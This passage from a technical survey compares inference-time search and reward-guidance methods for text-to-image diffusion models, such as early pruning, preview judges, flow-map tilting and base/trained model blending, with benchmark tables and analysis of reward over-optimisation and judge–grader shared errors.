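Methods that repeatedly branch from promising partial images sometimes raised the target reward but lowered other scores. With HPSv2 as the target on SDXL, a tree search called DSearch reached 0.311, compared with 0.304 for pruning and 0.298 for best-of-4. However, its GenEval score was 58.0, compared with 62.5 for pruning and 61.7 for best-of-4. Pruning is less likely to lower other scores in this way because every image it finishes is an ordinary sample from the base model.

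Guimarães and Perona expect smaller gains when the reward depends on fine detail, which appears late in sampling. They stored the scores of 32 candidates per prompt at every step and replayed many schedules without running the generator again, but the best schedules were hardly better than the default for prompt faithfulness.

### Keystone: a better judge for previews

A preview can predict ImageReward's final score well and still be a poor guide to whether the picture shows the four bananas the prompt asked for. In *Keystone*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well previews from step 8 of 40 predict this kind of correctness on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They paired candidates for the same prompt, one that GenEval would pass and one it would fail, and counted how often each judge ranked the correct one higher. Guessing would score 50%.

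| Judge | Counting, preview | Counting, finished | Position, preview | Position, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 52% | 72% | 57% | 66% |
| HPSv2.1 | 66% | 77% | 52% | 52% |
| VQAScore | 74% | 82% | 57% | 79% |
| Keystone | 86% | 93% | 87% | 97% |

ImageReward performs close to chance on previews of counting prompts, although the number of objects is often already visible. Keystone turns the prompt into specific questions and gives them to Jev, an off-the-shelf model that returns a probability for each allowed answer. For "four bananas", it asks whether there are exactly four and whether there are five or more. The image's score is usually the probability of its least certain requirement, so an attractive background can't make up for a missing object. Colours remain difficult, and Keystone ranked only 62% of colour pairs correctly from previews, and 57% when the prompt gave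 different colours to two objects.

Keystone's pruning search starts with eight candidates, keeps four at step 8 and two at step 16, and finishes both. An adaptive version runs one candidate to step 16 and finishes it if its score is at least 0.85. Otherwise it starts five more, runs them to the same step and finishes the best of the six. In the table, the two network runs that classifier-free guidance needs count as one denoiser call.

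| Method | Judge | Denoiser calls | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | none | 40 | 67.8 |
| Adaptive search | Keystone | 73 | 79.8 |
| Best-of-4 | ImageReward | 160 | 75.1 |
| Best-of-4 | Keystone | 160 | 79.1 |
| Pruning | ImageReward | 144 | 75 |
| Pruning | Keystone | 144 | 81.9 |
| Best-of-8 | ImageReward | 320 | 76.7 |
| Best-of-8 | Keystone | 320 | 82.0 |

With Keystone as the judge, pruning matches best-of-8 with 45% of the denoiser calls. With ImageReward, it only matches best-of-4, much as it did on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Early discarding therefore improves faithfulness only if the judge can assess faithfulness from a preview. The judge also matters more than the pruning, since replacing ImageReward with Keystone in best-of-4 adds 4.0 points and then switching to pruning adds another 2.8.

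Part of Keystone's advantage may come from its similarity to the GenEval benchmark. For position prompts, it uses Jev to draw boxes around the objects and applies GenEval's own rule to them. Fan and colleagues also chose how to phrase the questions by comparing the answers with GenEval's verdicts, although on separate prompts. Two checks suggest that this similarity does not explain the whole advantage. Jev still worked better for pruning than ImageReward or HPSv2.1 when given a single question about the whole prompt. Without further tuning, both searches also beat best-of-N with the strongest other verifier on T2I-CompBench and GenAI-Bench, on average across four base models, and these benchmarks use different scoring methods from GenEval.

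Pruning saves denoiser calls but may not shorten the wait for an image. It makes 14 calls to Jev per image, which cost about a tenth of a cent in total. The median call took 8.4 seconds. Calls for the same step run in parallel, but three rounds would still add about 25 seconds. A local judge could avoid the delay of calling an outside service, but it would use memory and computing time on the user's own hardware. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B answered the yes/no questions well enough for both searches to beat best-of-N with every verifier at the same number of denoiser calls.

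### Flash-BoN: rough drafts of whole images

Flash-BoN, from Rawal and colleagues, makes each preview cheaper instead of judging it earlier. Its drafts combine three shortcuts: they stop before the last denoising steps, skip some of the network's layers, and forecast the output of other layers from previous steps. The forecast continues the recent trend:

h_next ≈ h + Δ·h′ + ½Δ²·h″

Here h is a layer's latest stored output, Δ is the step size, and h′ and h″ are the output's rate of change and the change in that rate. If one number in the output was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 at three equally spaced steps, the forecast for the next step is 1.5 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 1.85.

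An automatic search, run once per model, takes two to four hours to choose the settings. It looks for the fastest drafts that still resemble the full-quality images for 120 test prompts. On Wan 2.1 1.3B, the resulting drafts are about four times as fast. They run for 48 or 49 steps. If the full sampler uses the usual 50, the drafts are nearly complete images, and refining the chosen one means running only the last step or two at full quality.

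With so many drafts, ratings alone often can't identify the best one. When the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B rated drafts with whole numbers up to 10, more than 80% of prompts had a tie for first place, and about 30% had at least 20 drafts sharing the top score. Flash-BoN therefore keeps the higher-rated half, compares drafts with similar ranks in pairs, halves the group again and compares every remaining draft with every other. Rawal and colleagues put the number of judge calls at about 1.5 per draft, but the number of comparisons in the final round grows with the square of the group size. For 64 drafts judged together, the procedure would need 64 ratings and 168 comparisons, or 3.6 calls per draft.

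The methods were compared by running time on H200 GPUs, one for generation and another for judging. The table gives the GenAI-Bench faithfulness score, averaged over time budgets up to 300 seconds.

| Method | Wan 2.1 1.3B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.645 | 0.594 |
| Flash-BoN drafts, without paired comparisons | 0.652 | 0.664 |
| Complete Flash-BoN | 0.666 | 0.680 |

On FLUX, most of the improvement comes from the fast drafts. On the small Wan model, where ordinary images are already quick to generate, two-thirds comes from the paired comparisons, which could also improve ordinary best-of-N. The complete Flash-BoN method matched best-of-N's 300-second score 3.3 times faster on Wan and 1.9 times faster on FLUX. Randomly chosen shortcuts did worse than best-of-N on both models because the drafts were too poor to rank reliably.

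Drafts also helped on FLUX.1-schnell, which needs only four steps. After 20 seconds, Flash-BoN scored 0.773, best-of-N 0.726 and the noise-optimisation method ReNO 0.720.

### Searching a smaller part of the noise

Spectral Evolution Search, from Ye and colleagues, finishes all its candidates but tries to need fewer of them. It is based on the observation that coarse patterns in the starting noise affect the image much more than fine ones. They derive this from the way the denoiser separates image from noise. An image has most of its power at low spatial frequencies, roughly in proportion to f^(−β), while noise has equal power at every frequency. At frequency f, a small change to the starting noise shrinks along with the noise until the image's power overtakes the noise's power. After that, it grows along with the image. Under several simplifying assumptions, the total effect is

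G(f) ∝ f^(−β/2)

For SDXL's compressed images, they measured β at about 1.29. A pattern 16 times finer therefore has only about a sixth of the effect.

The method splits the noise into coarse and fine parts with a wavelet transform and keeps the fine part fixed. For a 1,024 × 1,024 SDXL image, this reduces the search from 65,536 numbers to 256. It then repeats three operations:

1. Draw ten coarse patterns from a Gaussian distribution, combine each with the fixed fine part and generate the images.
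2. Score the images and keep the five best patterns found so far.
3. Move the Gaussian's mean and variance to match those five.

Twenty rounds use the fixed budget of 200 reward evaluations, or 10,000 denoising steps at 50 steps per image. Best-of-N had the same budget. Each column comes from separate runs that targeted that score.

| Base model | Method | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
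|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Best-of-200 | 43.30 | 23.77 | 30.86 | 1.54 | 6.35 |
| | Spectral Evolution Search | 43.53 | 23.97 | 31.45 | 1.62 | 6.55 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Best-of-200 | 39.50 | 23.17 | 30.10 | 1.67 | 6.80 |
| | Spectral Evolution Search | 40.18 | 23.35 | 30.68 | 1.79 | 7.03 |

The new method has the best score in every column, but its lead over the other method is much smaller than either method's improvement over a single image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a particle method had a slightly higher aesthetic score, 6.19 compared with 6.11. Each column reports only the score that guided the search, so the table can't show whether prompt faithfulness changed when a different score guided it.

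In an ablation on SDXL, the smaller search space and the evolving Gaussian worked better together than either did alone. Searching only the coarse patterns with the evolving Gaussian gave an aesthetic score of 6.49. Random search over the same patterns gave 6.28, no better than ordinary best-of-200, and the evolving Gaussian gave only 5.96 when it searched all the noise.

Ye and colleagues also combined the method with previews, scoring candidates on images from a four-step version of SDXL and using the full sampler for the final image. This cut the running time by about 85%. On FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, their search with 10-step previews scored higher than best-of-N with full 50-step images.

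They argue that fixing the fine part of the noise prevents reward hacking, because optimisation can't add the high-frequency patterns that DNO exploits. But coarse patterns control the layout, so the search could still favour an attractive composition that leaves out an object named in the prompt.

### Spending the saved computation

Discarding candidates early does not by itself push images further from the base model. In the example with 64 candidates, the final image is still one of 64 independent samples, so its KL divergence from the base model is at most 3.2 nats, the same bound as for best-of-64. With all 3,200 calls, the search could start with 209 candidates, keep 52 and finish 13. The bound would then rise to 4.3 nats, and the search would be more likely to select an image that the reward model overrates.

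When the scorer takes the prompt as input, adding candidates has shown diminishing gains in prompt faithfulness more than harm to it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N with ImageReward raised GenEval from 67.8 to 72.4 with two candidates, 75.1 with four and 76.7 with eight. Eight candidates is a small search, but Guimarães and Perona grouped images by ImageReward and found that GenEval levelled off among the highest-scoring groups. A larger search would therefore mostly raise the reward rather than GenEval.

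Rawal and colleagues suspect over-optimisation when ImageReward is used to select drafts. On Wan 2.1 1.3B, selecting with ImageReward raised the average ImageReward score from 0.33 to about 1.22 in the first batch, while selecting with HPSv3 or VQAScore raised it only to about 0.6. For the prompt "a plate without a banana but with two apples", the picture selected with ImageReward contained a banana and had the highest ImageReward score of all the selected images. Their figure of a 270% improvement exaggerates the problem because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. The score also stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds, so this experiment does not show that adding candidates made the over-optimisation worse.

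The risk is clearer when the reward doesn't depend on the prompt. When Riise and colleagues searched by aesthetic score, adding candidates kept raising that score while CLIPScore fell slightly further. A user who puts the saved computation into a larger search of this kind therefore gets a higher aesthetic score but loses some prompt faithfulness.

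## Using prompt faithfulness itself as the reward

Even a reward model that takes the prompt as input, such as ImageReward, can give a higher score to a picture that does not follow the prompt than to one that does. The obvious remedy is to use a score for prompt faithfulness as the target reward. The search can still raise this score without making the picture more faithful, because the score can be wrong. The trade-off between reward and faithfulness therefore remains, alongside the trade-off with inference cost.

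### Turning an answer into a score

The usual judge is a vision-language model that receives the picture and a yes/no question. Before answering, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every possible next word. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, build the reward from two of these:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−[logit(Yes) − logit(No)]))

If "Yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "No" has 0.5, a softmax over the two gives a reward of 0.82. This is nearly the same as VQAScore, which computes the probability of "Yes" over all words instead of just these two. A probability can rank two pictures that would both get a "Yes". It is also differentiable, so a sampler can follow its gradient.

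The gradient is proportional to r(1 − r), so it shrinks as r approaches 0 or 1. This factor is 0.25 when "Yes" and "No" are equally likely and 0.0025 when the logit for "No" is higher by 6. An image that clearly doesn't match the prompt therefore gives the sampler very little guidance.

### Replacing the blurred preview

Early clean estimates add to the problem, since nobody can read the time from a blurred clock. Sabour and colleagues replace the clean estimate with the output of a *flow map*, a network that jumps from a partial picture to the finished picture that the deterministic sampler would reach. This gives one sharp picture instead of an average of many. If s is the progress of sampling, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished image, and X_s(x) is the flow map's prediction, the reward for a partial picture x is

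r_s(x) = s · r(X_s(x))

The factor s phases in the reward. Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT) adds the gradient of r_s to each denoising step, and at intervals it copies the highest-scoring candidates and drops the rest. Training a flow map for FLUX.1-dev took about four hours on eight A100 graphics cards, and the same map works with any reward.

In a two-dimensional toy problem with 500 steps, samplers that used the flow map, the clean estimate or no preview all reached an average reward of about 0.97. Only the flow-map samples were close to the reward-tilted distribution, with an MMD (the distance behind CMMD) of 0.03. The other two samplers collapsed into small clumps, with an MMD of about 3.5 or more. However, that test used proper resampling, while the image experiments keep only the top candidates and so search for a good picture rather than sample the tilted distribution.

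### The clock with 4:45 written on it

For the prompt "An analog clock showing exactly 4:45", Sabour and colleagues first used the question "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced an image with the text "4:45" on the clock face, and the judge scored it highly although the hands did not show that time. Over-optimisation is therefore possible even when the reward is meant to measure only faithfulness.

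One remedy is to ask the judge a longer question that rules out such tricks. This worked when there were only a few to exclude. With four or more conditions in one question, it became hard to tell what was affecting the judge's answers, and the search settled on local optima.

Splitting the question worked better. Sabour and colleagues asked separately whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, the minute hand at 9 and the second hand at 12, then added the three rewards. None of these questions mentions "4:45", so writing the time on the clock face no longer satisfies them. Moving one hand into place also raises the sum, whereas the answer to a single question about the time may stay a firm "No" until every hand is right. Each added question requires another run of the judge.

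A sum, like Soft-TIFA's arithmetic mean, can still rank a picture higher when it clearly fails one requirement. A clock with rewards of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 beats one with 0.65 on each question. Multiplying the rewards or using only the lowest, as Keystone usually does, would reverse the choice. The questions can also miss errors. At 4:45 the hour hand should be three-quarters of the way from 4 to 5, but any position between them passes the first question. No set of questions helps if the judge can't read a clock. Sabour and colleagues show successful pictures but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often the split questions work.

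### When the judge and the benchmark make the same mistakes

A benchmark may fail to catch a trick like the written "4:45" if its grader is a question-answering model similar to the judge that guides the search. In an example with invented numbers, the base model gets a prompt right 20% of the time. Both the judge and the grader accept every correct picture, but each also accepts 10% of the incorrect ones. The search runs until the judge accepts a picture.

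| | Actually correct | Grader with unrelated errors | Grader with the same errors as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20% | 28% | 28% |
| With search | 71% | 74% | 100% |

The two graders are equally accurate on unguided pictures. On pictures found by the search, one is off by 3 points and the other by 29, because the search selects pictures that the judge scores wrongly. A grader's accuracy on unguided pictures therefore doesn't show whether it can evaluate guided ones.

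This matters for the main test of FMTT, which used UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts. The reward and the grades came from two different vision-language models, Skywork-VL Reward and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B respectively. The reward model had to judge whether the prompt was a correct caption, and to answer "No" if the picture was not sharp, so the reward also partly measured visual quality. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the grader marked as met. The counts of denoiser calls seem to cover all four pictures that the benchmark requires for each prompt.

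| Method | Denoiser calls | Overall | Logical reasoning | Text in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, no search | 180 | 61.8 | 24.1 | 30.2 |
| Best-of-N | 11,520 | 73.8 | 45.2 | 44.8 |
| FMTT with clean estimates | 11,520 | 72.9 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
| FMTT, one-step flow map | 3,840 | 74.9 | 46.3 | 46.6 |
| FMTT, two-step flow map | 6,720 | 75.6 | 46.8 | 47.7 |
| FLUX.1-schnell with best-of-N | 1,024 | 77.4 | 51.2 | 35.6 |

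With the flow map, FMTT scores slightly higher than best-of-N and makes a third to three-fifths as many calls. With clean estimates, following the gradient brings no gain. The flow map's saving in running time is probably smaller than its saving in calls, because the count leaves out the judge, which FMTT has to run during sampling as well as at the end. The count apparently also leaves out backward passes, since FMTT with clean estimates has the same count as best-of-N with equally many candidates, even though it also computes gradients.

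The last row weakens the case for FMTT. FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of the same generator, gets the highest overall score with plain selection and far fewer calls, though it is worse at writing text. Sabour and colleagues suggest that its training made its images less varied but more reliable. They argue that selection would still fail on requests such as the clock, which a generator hardly ever gets right by chance. This is plausible, but the benchmark average does not test it.

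The gains from the yes/no reward were measured by having one vision-language model grade another's choices, without human raters. The detector-based test on GenEval doesn't show whether the judge and the grader share errors, because FMTT followed a different reward there, a blend of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and CLIPScore. It scored 0.79 with 1,400 calls, compared with 0.75 for best-of-N with 1,440 and 0.65 without search.

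### What a larger judge costs, and where it helps

Riise and colleagues measured how much time a larger judge can add to a search. Their generator, Infinity-2B, is autoregressive, not a diffusion model, and takes about 800 milliseconds per picture. Checking the picture with LLaVA-OneVision adds another 500 milliseconds, 20 times as long as ImageReward needs, and takes nine times as much memory. In a search over 195 pictures, judging takes 98 seconds per prompt with LLaVA-OneVision and 5 seconds with ImageReward.

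The next table shows how the extra time affected results on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, when both verifiers guided the same beam search. LLaVA-OneVision gave only yes-or-no answers here, so ImageReward broke the ties.

| Verifier | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Numeracy | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
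| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

For colours, shapes and textures, the verifier that needs less compute is as good as LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-OneVision is better at positions and counts. An object detector scores the spatial prompts, so LLaVA-OneVision's lead on them is unlikely to come from errors that two question-answering models share. Beam search also raised Infinity's GenEval score from 0.67 to 0.83 and its position score from 0.25 to 0.51. These detector-based scores are further support, but they do not distinguish between the two verifiers.

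In another experiment, Riise and colleagues raised Infinity's sampling temperature to make its candidates more varied. With ImageReward as the verifier, the numeracy score rose from 0.62 to 0.64, but the spatial score slipped from 0.30 to 0.29. More variety helps only if the verifier can recognise the better pictures, so the result suggests that ImageReward falls behind on positions because it has trouble recognising which pictures place objects correctly.

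The time per check and the verifiers' strengths should carry over to diffusion models, since they depend on the finished image and not on how it was made. The ratio of checking time to generation time will differ, because FLUX.1-dev is so much slower than Infinity that half a second of checking adds only around 2% to its time. These figures cover only forward passes, and following the verifier's gradient, as FMTT does, takes more time and memory.

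Gao and colleagues reached a different conclusion about running time because they tested smaller verifiers. ImageReward and HPSv2 took 40 to 60 milliseconds per check, a negligible share of the total. In beam search, most of the time went into decoding partial images for the verifier to score. They also found that searching with ImageReward raised the ImageReward score much more clearly than GenEval accuracy.

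### PreviewDiff: a judge that also writes corrections

A score tells the sampler which candidate is better, but not what is wrong with it. In PreviewDiff, Subramaniam and colleagues have a vision-language model write short corrections as well:

1. Denoise a few starting noises to an early checkpoint and decode their clean estimates.
2. Have the judge score each preview from 0 to 1 and write corrections, such as a request for a missing object.
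3. For each correction, append it to the original prompt, add a little fresh noise to the clean estimate and denoise it to the next checkpoint.
4. Score the new previews, keep the best few and repeat from step 2 with these.
5. Finish the remaining pictures and return the one with the highest score.

The original prompt stays in place because a complete rewrite might drop a requirement that the picture already meets. The fresh noise in step 3 takes the picture back only a few steps, so most of the scene remains. If the generator accepts a negative prompt (a description of what to avoid), part of the criticism goes into it.

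Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both guided the search and graded the results, on a scale of up to 4 points, so the table also includes scores from two other graders, Qwen3-VL-8B and BLIP. Gemini and Qwen3-VL-8B graded pictures for GenEval 2 prompts, and BLIP answered questions about pictures for T2I-CompBench++.

| Base model | Method | Gemini | Qwen3-VL | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Best-of-N | 2.09 | 1.74 | 0.40 |
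| | PreviewDiff | 2.29 | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Best-of-N | 1.75 | 1.71 | 0.20 |
| | PreviewDiff | 1.97 | 1.89 | 0.26 |
| FLUX.2 (9B) | Best-of-N | 2.78 | 1.88 | 0.73 |
| | PreviewDiff | 3.11 | 1.98 | 0.79 |

PreviewDiff scores highest with every grader. On FLUX.2, its lead shrinks from 0.34 points with Gemini to 0.11 with Qwen3-VL. This could be a sign of shared error, or Qwen3-VL may be less sensitive, since its average score is the same for PreviewDiff's SDXL and FLUX.2 pictures, while Gemini's averages differ by 0.8 points. The scores for Stable Diffusion 3.5 are surprisingly low. People judged its Large version far more faithful than SDXL on the original GenEval prompts, so the setup here may have been faulty.

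Human ratings provide the best evidence on whether faithfulness improved. Nine people compared SDXL pictures from PreviewDiff, best-of-N and EvoSearch, an evolutionary search, on 360 GenEval 2 prompts without knowing which method made each picture. They preferred PreviewDiff to both, by a larger margin for content than for style. The judge was told to look at objects, counts and relations, so a real gain in faithfulness should show up more in content than in style. The raters could not declare a tie, which makes the style comparison noisier.

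It is less clear that the corrections themselves improve the pictures. Leaving them out of the prompt lowered the Gemini score on SDXL only from 2.29 to 2.285. Asking the judge for a number without written criticism lowered it to 2.06, slightly below best-of-N. These results are hard to reconcile if the criticism acts through the prompt, as it is supposed to. Perhaps writing down what is wrong with a preview helps the judge score it more accurately.

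Subramaniam and colleagues report compute in denoising steps and judge calls but give no running times. If the search keeps B previews and tries M corrections for each, with one restart per correction, every round adds B × M judge calls. These can run in parallel, but each round has to wait for the one before it, whereas best-of-N can generate and score all its pictures at once. PreviewDiff's lead over best-of-N also shrinks as the number of denoising steps grows. On SDXL, PreviewDiff's score rose from 2.17 to 2.86 and best-of-N's from 1.91 to 2.71, so the lead fell from 0.26 to 0.15. Exact counts and relations remain difficult. For example, when the prompt asked for umbrellas under a sheep, PreviewDiff drew sheep under umbrellas.

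### TILT: using the generator as its own judge

Another way to avoid sharing errors with a question-answering benchmark is to do without a question-answering judge. In *TILT* (Dutta, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the reward comes from the diffusion model itself. The method targets a common failure, in which a prompt for an animal and an object produces only one of them. For a prompt C that contains the concepts c₁, …, c_K, the reward is

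R(x) = Σ w_i · [log p(x|C) − log p(x|c_i)]

where the weights w_i add up to 1. It is high when the full prompt explains the picture better than the single concepts do. A picture of a cat alone fits "cat" at least as well as "a cat and a dog", so it earns little.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, but the denoiser's errors can stand in for them. TILT adds noise to the clean estimate, has the denoiser predict that noise under a given text c, and calls the average squared error E_c. A small error means that the text fits the picture well. The reward becomes, up to scale,

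R(x) ≈ Σ w_i · (E_{c_i} − E_C)

Suppose a picture with only a cat has errors of 0.52 for the full prompt, 0.49 for "cat" and 0.55 for "dog". With equal weights, its reward is 0. A picture with both animals might have errors of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.53, which give a reward of 0.03. TILT uses the same random noise for every text, so much of the chance variation cancels. It then moves the clean estimate along the reward's gradient, as MPGD does, during the first 5 of 50 denoising steps.

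Dutta and colleagues tested TILT on SDXL with GenEval's prompts, but scored the pictures with VQAScore and HPSv3 instead of GenEval's detector. VQAScore rose from 0.393 to 0.519 and HPSv3 from 5.50 to 6.12. The size of the gain is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives SDXL a VQAScore of 0.483 on the same benchmark. CFG++, a small change to classifier-free guidance, scored nearly as high, at 0.507 and 5.98. On four sets of T2I-CompBench prompts, TILT had the highest HPSv3 every time but the highest VQAScore only for shapes.

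Dutta and colleagues compared CLIP and TILT's reward directly by running Feynman–Kac steering with four particles on each. CLIP raised VQAScore to 0.563 and TILT's reward raised it to 0.530. With BLIP as the grader, the two were almost equal, at 0.450 and 0.446, compared with 0.339 for SDXL alone. This is a good result for TILT's reward, which needs no outside model. All three graders are separate from the generator, so they provide a more independent check than the one in the FMTT test, but no people rated the pictures.

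TILT does not need memory for a separate judge, but it calls the denoiser more often. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge the extra passes but do not report a running time, so the estimate here is based on their settings. For a prompt with two concepts, the GenEval runs make 13 corrections, each using two noise samples for each of three texts. That adds 78 denoiser calls to the 100 in an ordinary run with classifier-free guidance, not counting any backward passes.

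In one of their ablations, VQAScore fell in all six comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.024, when they used more noise samples to estimate the reward. More samples should make the estimate more accurate, which should improve the pictures if the reward measures faithfulness. Most of the drops are small, but their consistency suggests that a more accurate estimate of this reward is no better a guide to faithfulness.

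The generator's errors in interpreting prompts also remain. If SDXL has not learned to distinguish a correct picture from an incorrect one, its denoising errors can't reflect the difference. For "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", TILT produced a green bus and a purple bus.

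## Blending a base model with a reward-trained one

Search methods spend extra computation on every image to raise its reward. Training can instead build the reward into the generator's weights once, and generating an image then takes no longer than usual. However, training also fixes the strength of the reward, and strong training makes images more alike. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measured this loss of diversity on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a recent training method. Within 30 training steps, the score from ImageReward, which was not used in training, rose from 0.84 to 1.12 on GenEval's prompts, while a diversity score fell from 0.302 to 0.179. Blending runs the base model alongside the trained one and mixes their predictions, so a user can choose the strength of the reward for each image.

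### Why mixing changes the reward weight

If training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective with inverse reward weight β, the trained model samples the reward-tilted distribution p_β ∝ p · exp(r/β). A geometric mixture of the base and trained models with weight w is

p^(1−w) · p_β^w ∝ p^(1−w) · p^w · exp(wr/β) = p · exp(wr/β)

The mixture is therefore reward-tilted too, with λ = w/β. Setting w to 0 gives the base model, and 1 gives the trained model. Values above 1 apply the reward more strongly than training did. If the trained model in the three-image example matches λ = 1, it produces the unfaithful image C 34% of the time. With w = 0.5 the share falls to 20%, and with w = 3 it rises to 86%.

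A sampler doesn't need to compute these probabilities. A perfectly trained denoiser predicts −√(1 − ᾱ_t) times the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at step t. Taking logarithms turns the product of powers into a weighted sum, which gives

ε_mix = (1 − w) · ε_base + w · ε_trained

The formula has the same form as classifier-free guidance. Each sampling step takes two denoiser calls, one for each model, or four if both models also use classifier-free guidance.

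### Where the mixture is only approximate

The last formula mixes the two distributions of noisy images. An exact sampler would first mix the distributions of finished images and then add noise, which gives a different result. Up to a constant, reward training multiplies the probability of a noisy picture by E[exp(r/β) | x_t]. The factors for a mixture with weight w are therefore

mixed predictions: (E[exp(r/β) | x_t])^w

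exact sampling: E[exp(wr/β) | x_t]

With β = 1 and w = 3, exact sampling gives a factor of 47 to a noisy picture that could still become A, B or C with the base probabilities, and a factor of 20 to one that is certain to become B. It therefore favours the undecided picture, which might become the high-reward image C. Mixing gives them factors of 10 and 20, so it favours the picture that will become B. The error is much smaller at w = 0.5, where mixing gives the undecided picture a factor of 1.47 instead of the exact 1.37. It also disappears late in sampling, when the noisy picture almost determines the reward.

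*DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) compared the approximation with SDXL models trained separately at six values of β. In 15 comparisons with w between 0 and 1, the average PickScore of the blended images differed from the separately trained model's by 0.04 on average and 0.11 at most. The scores had a standard deviation of only 0.14, so a difference of 0.11 is not negligible. Matching averages also wouldn't prove that the two sets of images have the same distribution.

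Image quality deteriorated when they raised w well above 1. If both models use the same noise level σ_t, as their main derivation assumes, the combined variance of a denoising step is σ_t² for every w. It therefore cannot become negative, although they warn that extrapolation can make it so. A more likely cause of the deterioration is that extrapolation pushes images outside the range where the two networks predict well, or exploits errors in the reward.

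### Annealed Importance Guidance: the base model first

An early blending method changes the mixture during sampling. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the trained model the weight

w_t = (1 − t/T)^k

With k = 2, this weight is 0% at the start, 6% after a quarter of the steps, 25% halfway through and 100% at the end. The base model therefore controls the early steps, which determine the layout, and the trained model controls the details.

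Jena and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL to raise either PickScore or HPSv2. They used DRaFT, which updates the weights with the reward's gradient, and backpropagated through only the last of 25 denoising steps. DRaFT has no KL penalty, so β is effectively zero. The derivation above doesn't apply in that case, so w_t doesn't correspond to any reward weight.

The paper compares blending with two other ways to preserve diversity. One adds a KL penalty during training, which requires a new training run for each penalty strength. The other scales down the LoRA adapter, the small set of extra weights that stores the changes made in training. For models trained on PickScore, blending gave the best combinations of reward and diversity, with diversity measured by how fully the images covered the base model's range. Its lead was smaller for models trained on HPSv2. In a study with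 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, participants preferred the blended images to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality.

Blending hardly improved prompt faithfulness. DRaFT's CLIPScore was consistently below the base model's, though blending usually lowered it less than scaling the adapter did. Jena and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't significantly improve the match with the prompt. If the base model leaves out an object in the early steps, the trained model can restyle the picture later but rarely adds the object.

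A simpler version switches from the base model to the trained one partway through sampling, so it needs one denoiser call per step instead of two. *RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a longer base-model phase generally increases diversity but lowers reward. They improved this trade-off by also using these hybrid runs to produce training images. At the same reward, their model's images were up to 44% more diverse than those of a model trained with NFT, a standard method.

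### Reinforcement Learning Guidance: a control for strength

In *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used the same w at every step and often set it above 1. They applied this to models that other groups had trained and published, so they needed compute only for sampling. With 20 steps, an image takes 40 denoiser calls, or 80 with classifier-free guidance. The table shows three versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each trained for a different target.

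| Training target | Score | w = 0 | w = 1 | Higher w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | PickScore | 21.75 | 23.29 | 23.58 (w = 2.2) |
| | ImageReward | 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.39 (w = 2.2) |
| GenEval | GenEval | 64.44 | 93.20 | 94.35 (w = 1.4) |
| Accuracy of written text | Text accuracy | 54.3% | 88.6% | 93.0% (w = 2.8) |
| | Aesthetic score | 5.40 | 5.20 | 5.00 (w = 2.8) |

Most of the improvement comes from training, which raised the score on GenEval's position prompts from 23 to 94 without any search. The score is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because GenEval's checks supplied the training reward. The further gain from raising w to 1.4 is small enough to be due to chance, especially since 1.4 was the best of several settings.

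Extrapolating the PickScore model raised PickScore but left ImageReward, the held-out score, unchanged, so there is no evidence of a real improvement. The text model has a clearer trade-off, since writing the requested words more accurately made the pictures less attractive. Values of w below 1 are useful here because at w = 0.6, the blend has 86% of the trained model's gain in text accuracy but 75% of its loss in aesthetic score. Using the trained model for 86% of the images and the base model for the rest would give 86% of both, so blending is slightly better than alternating between the models.

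In Jin and colleagues' one-dimensional test of their derivation, the samples closely matched the predicted distributions, but the image experiments showed its limits. For a model trained to produce large JPEG files, raising w from 1 to 1.6 increased the average size from 1.35 to 1.43 times the base model's, but w = 3 reduced it to 1.37. With exact sampling, the mean reward could not fall as w increased, because it would change at a rate of Var(r)/β, which is never negative. Jin and colleagues also note that GRPO, the method used to train all three models in the table, doesn't lead to the distribution p · exp(r/β) that the derivation assumes.

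The formula can also be written as ε_base + w · (ε_trained − ε_base), where the difference in brackets is the effect of reward training on the model's prediction. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) computes this difference using a small model before and after training, and adds it to the prediction of a larger model from the same family. This avoids training the larger model but requires running three models at every step.

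### Diffusion Blend: mixing several rewards

Diffusion Blend extends the idea to users who want to balance several rewards. Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Blend*, train one model for each reward and then mix the models' predictions. With two rewards and a share a for the first, the mixture is

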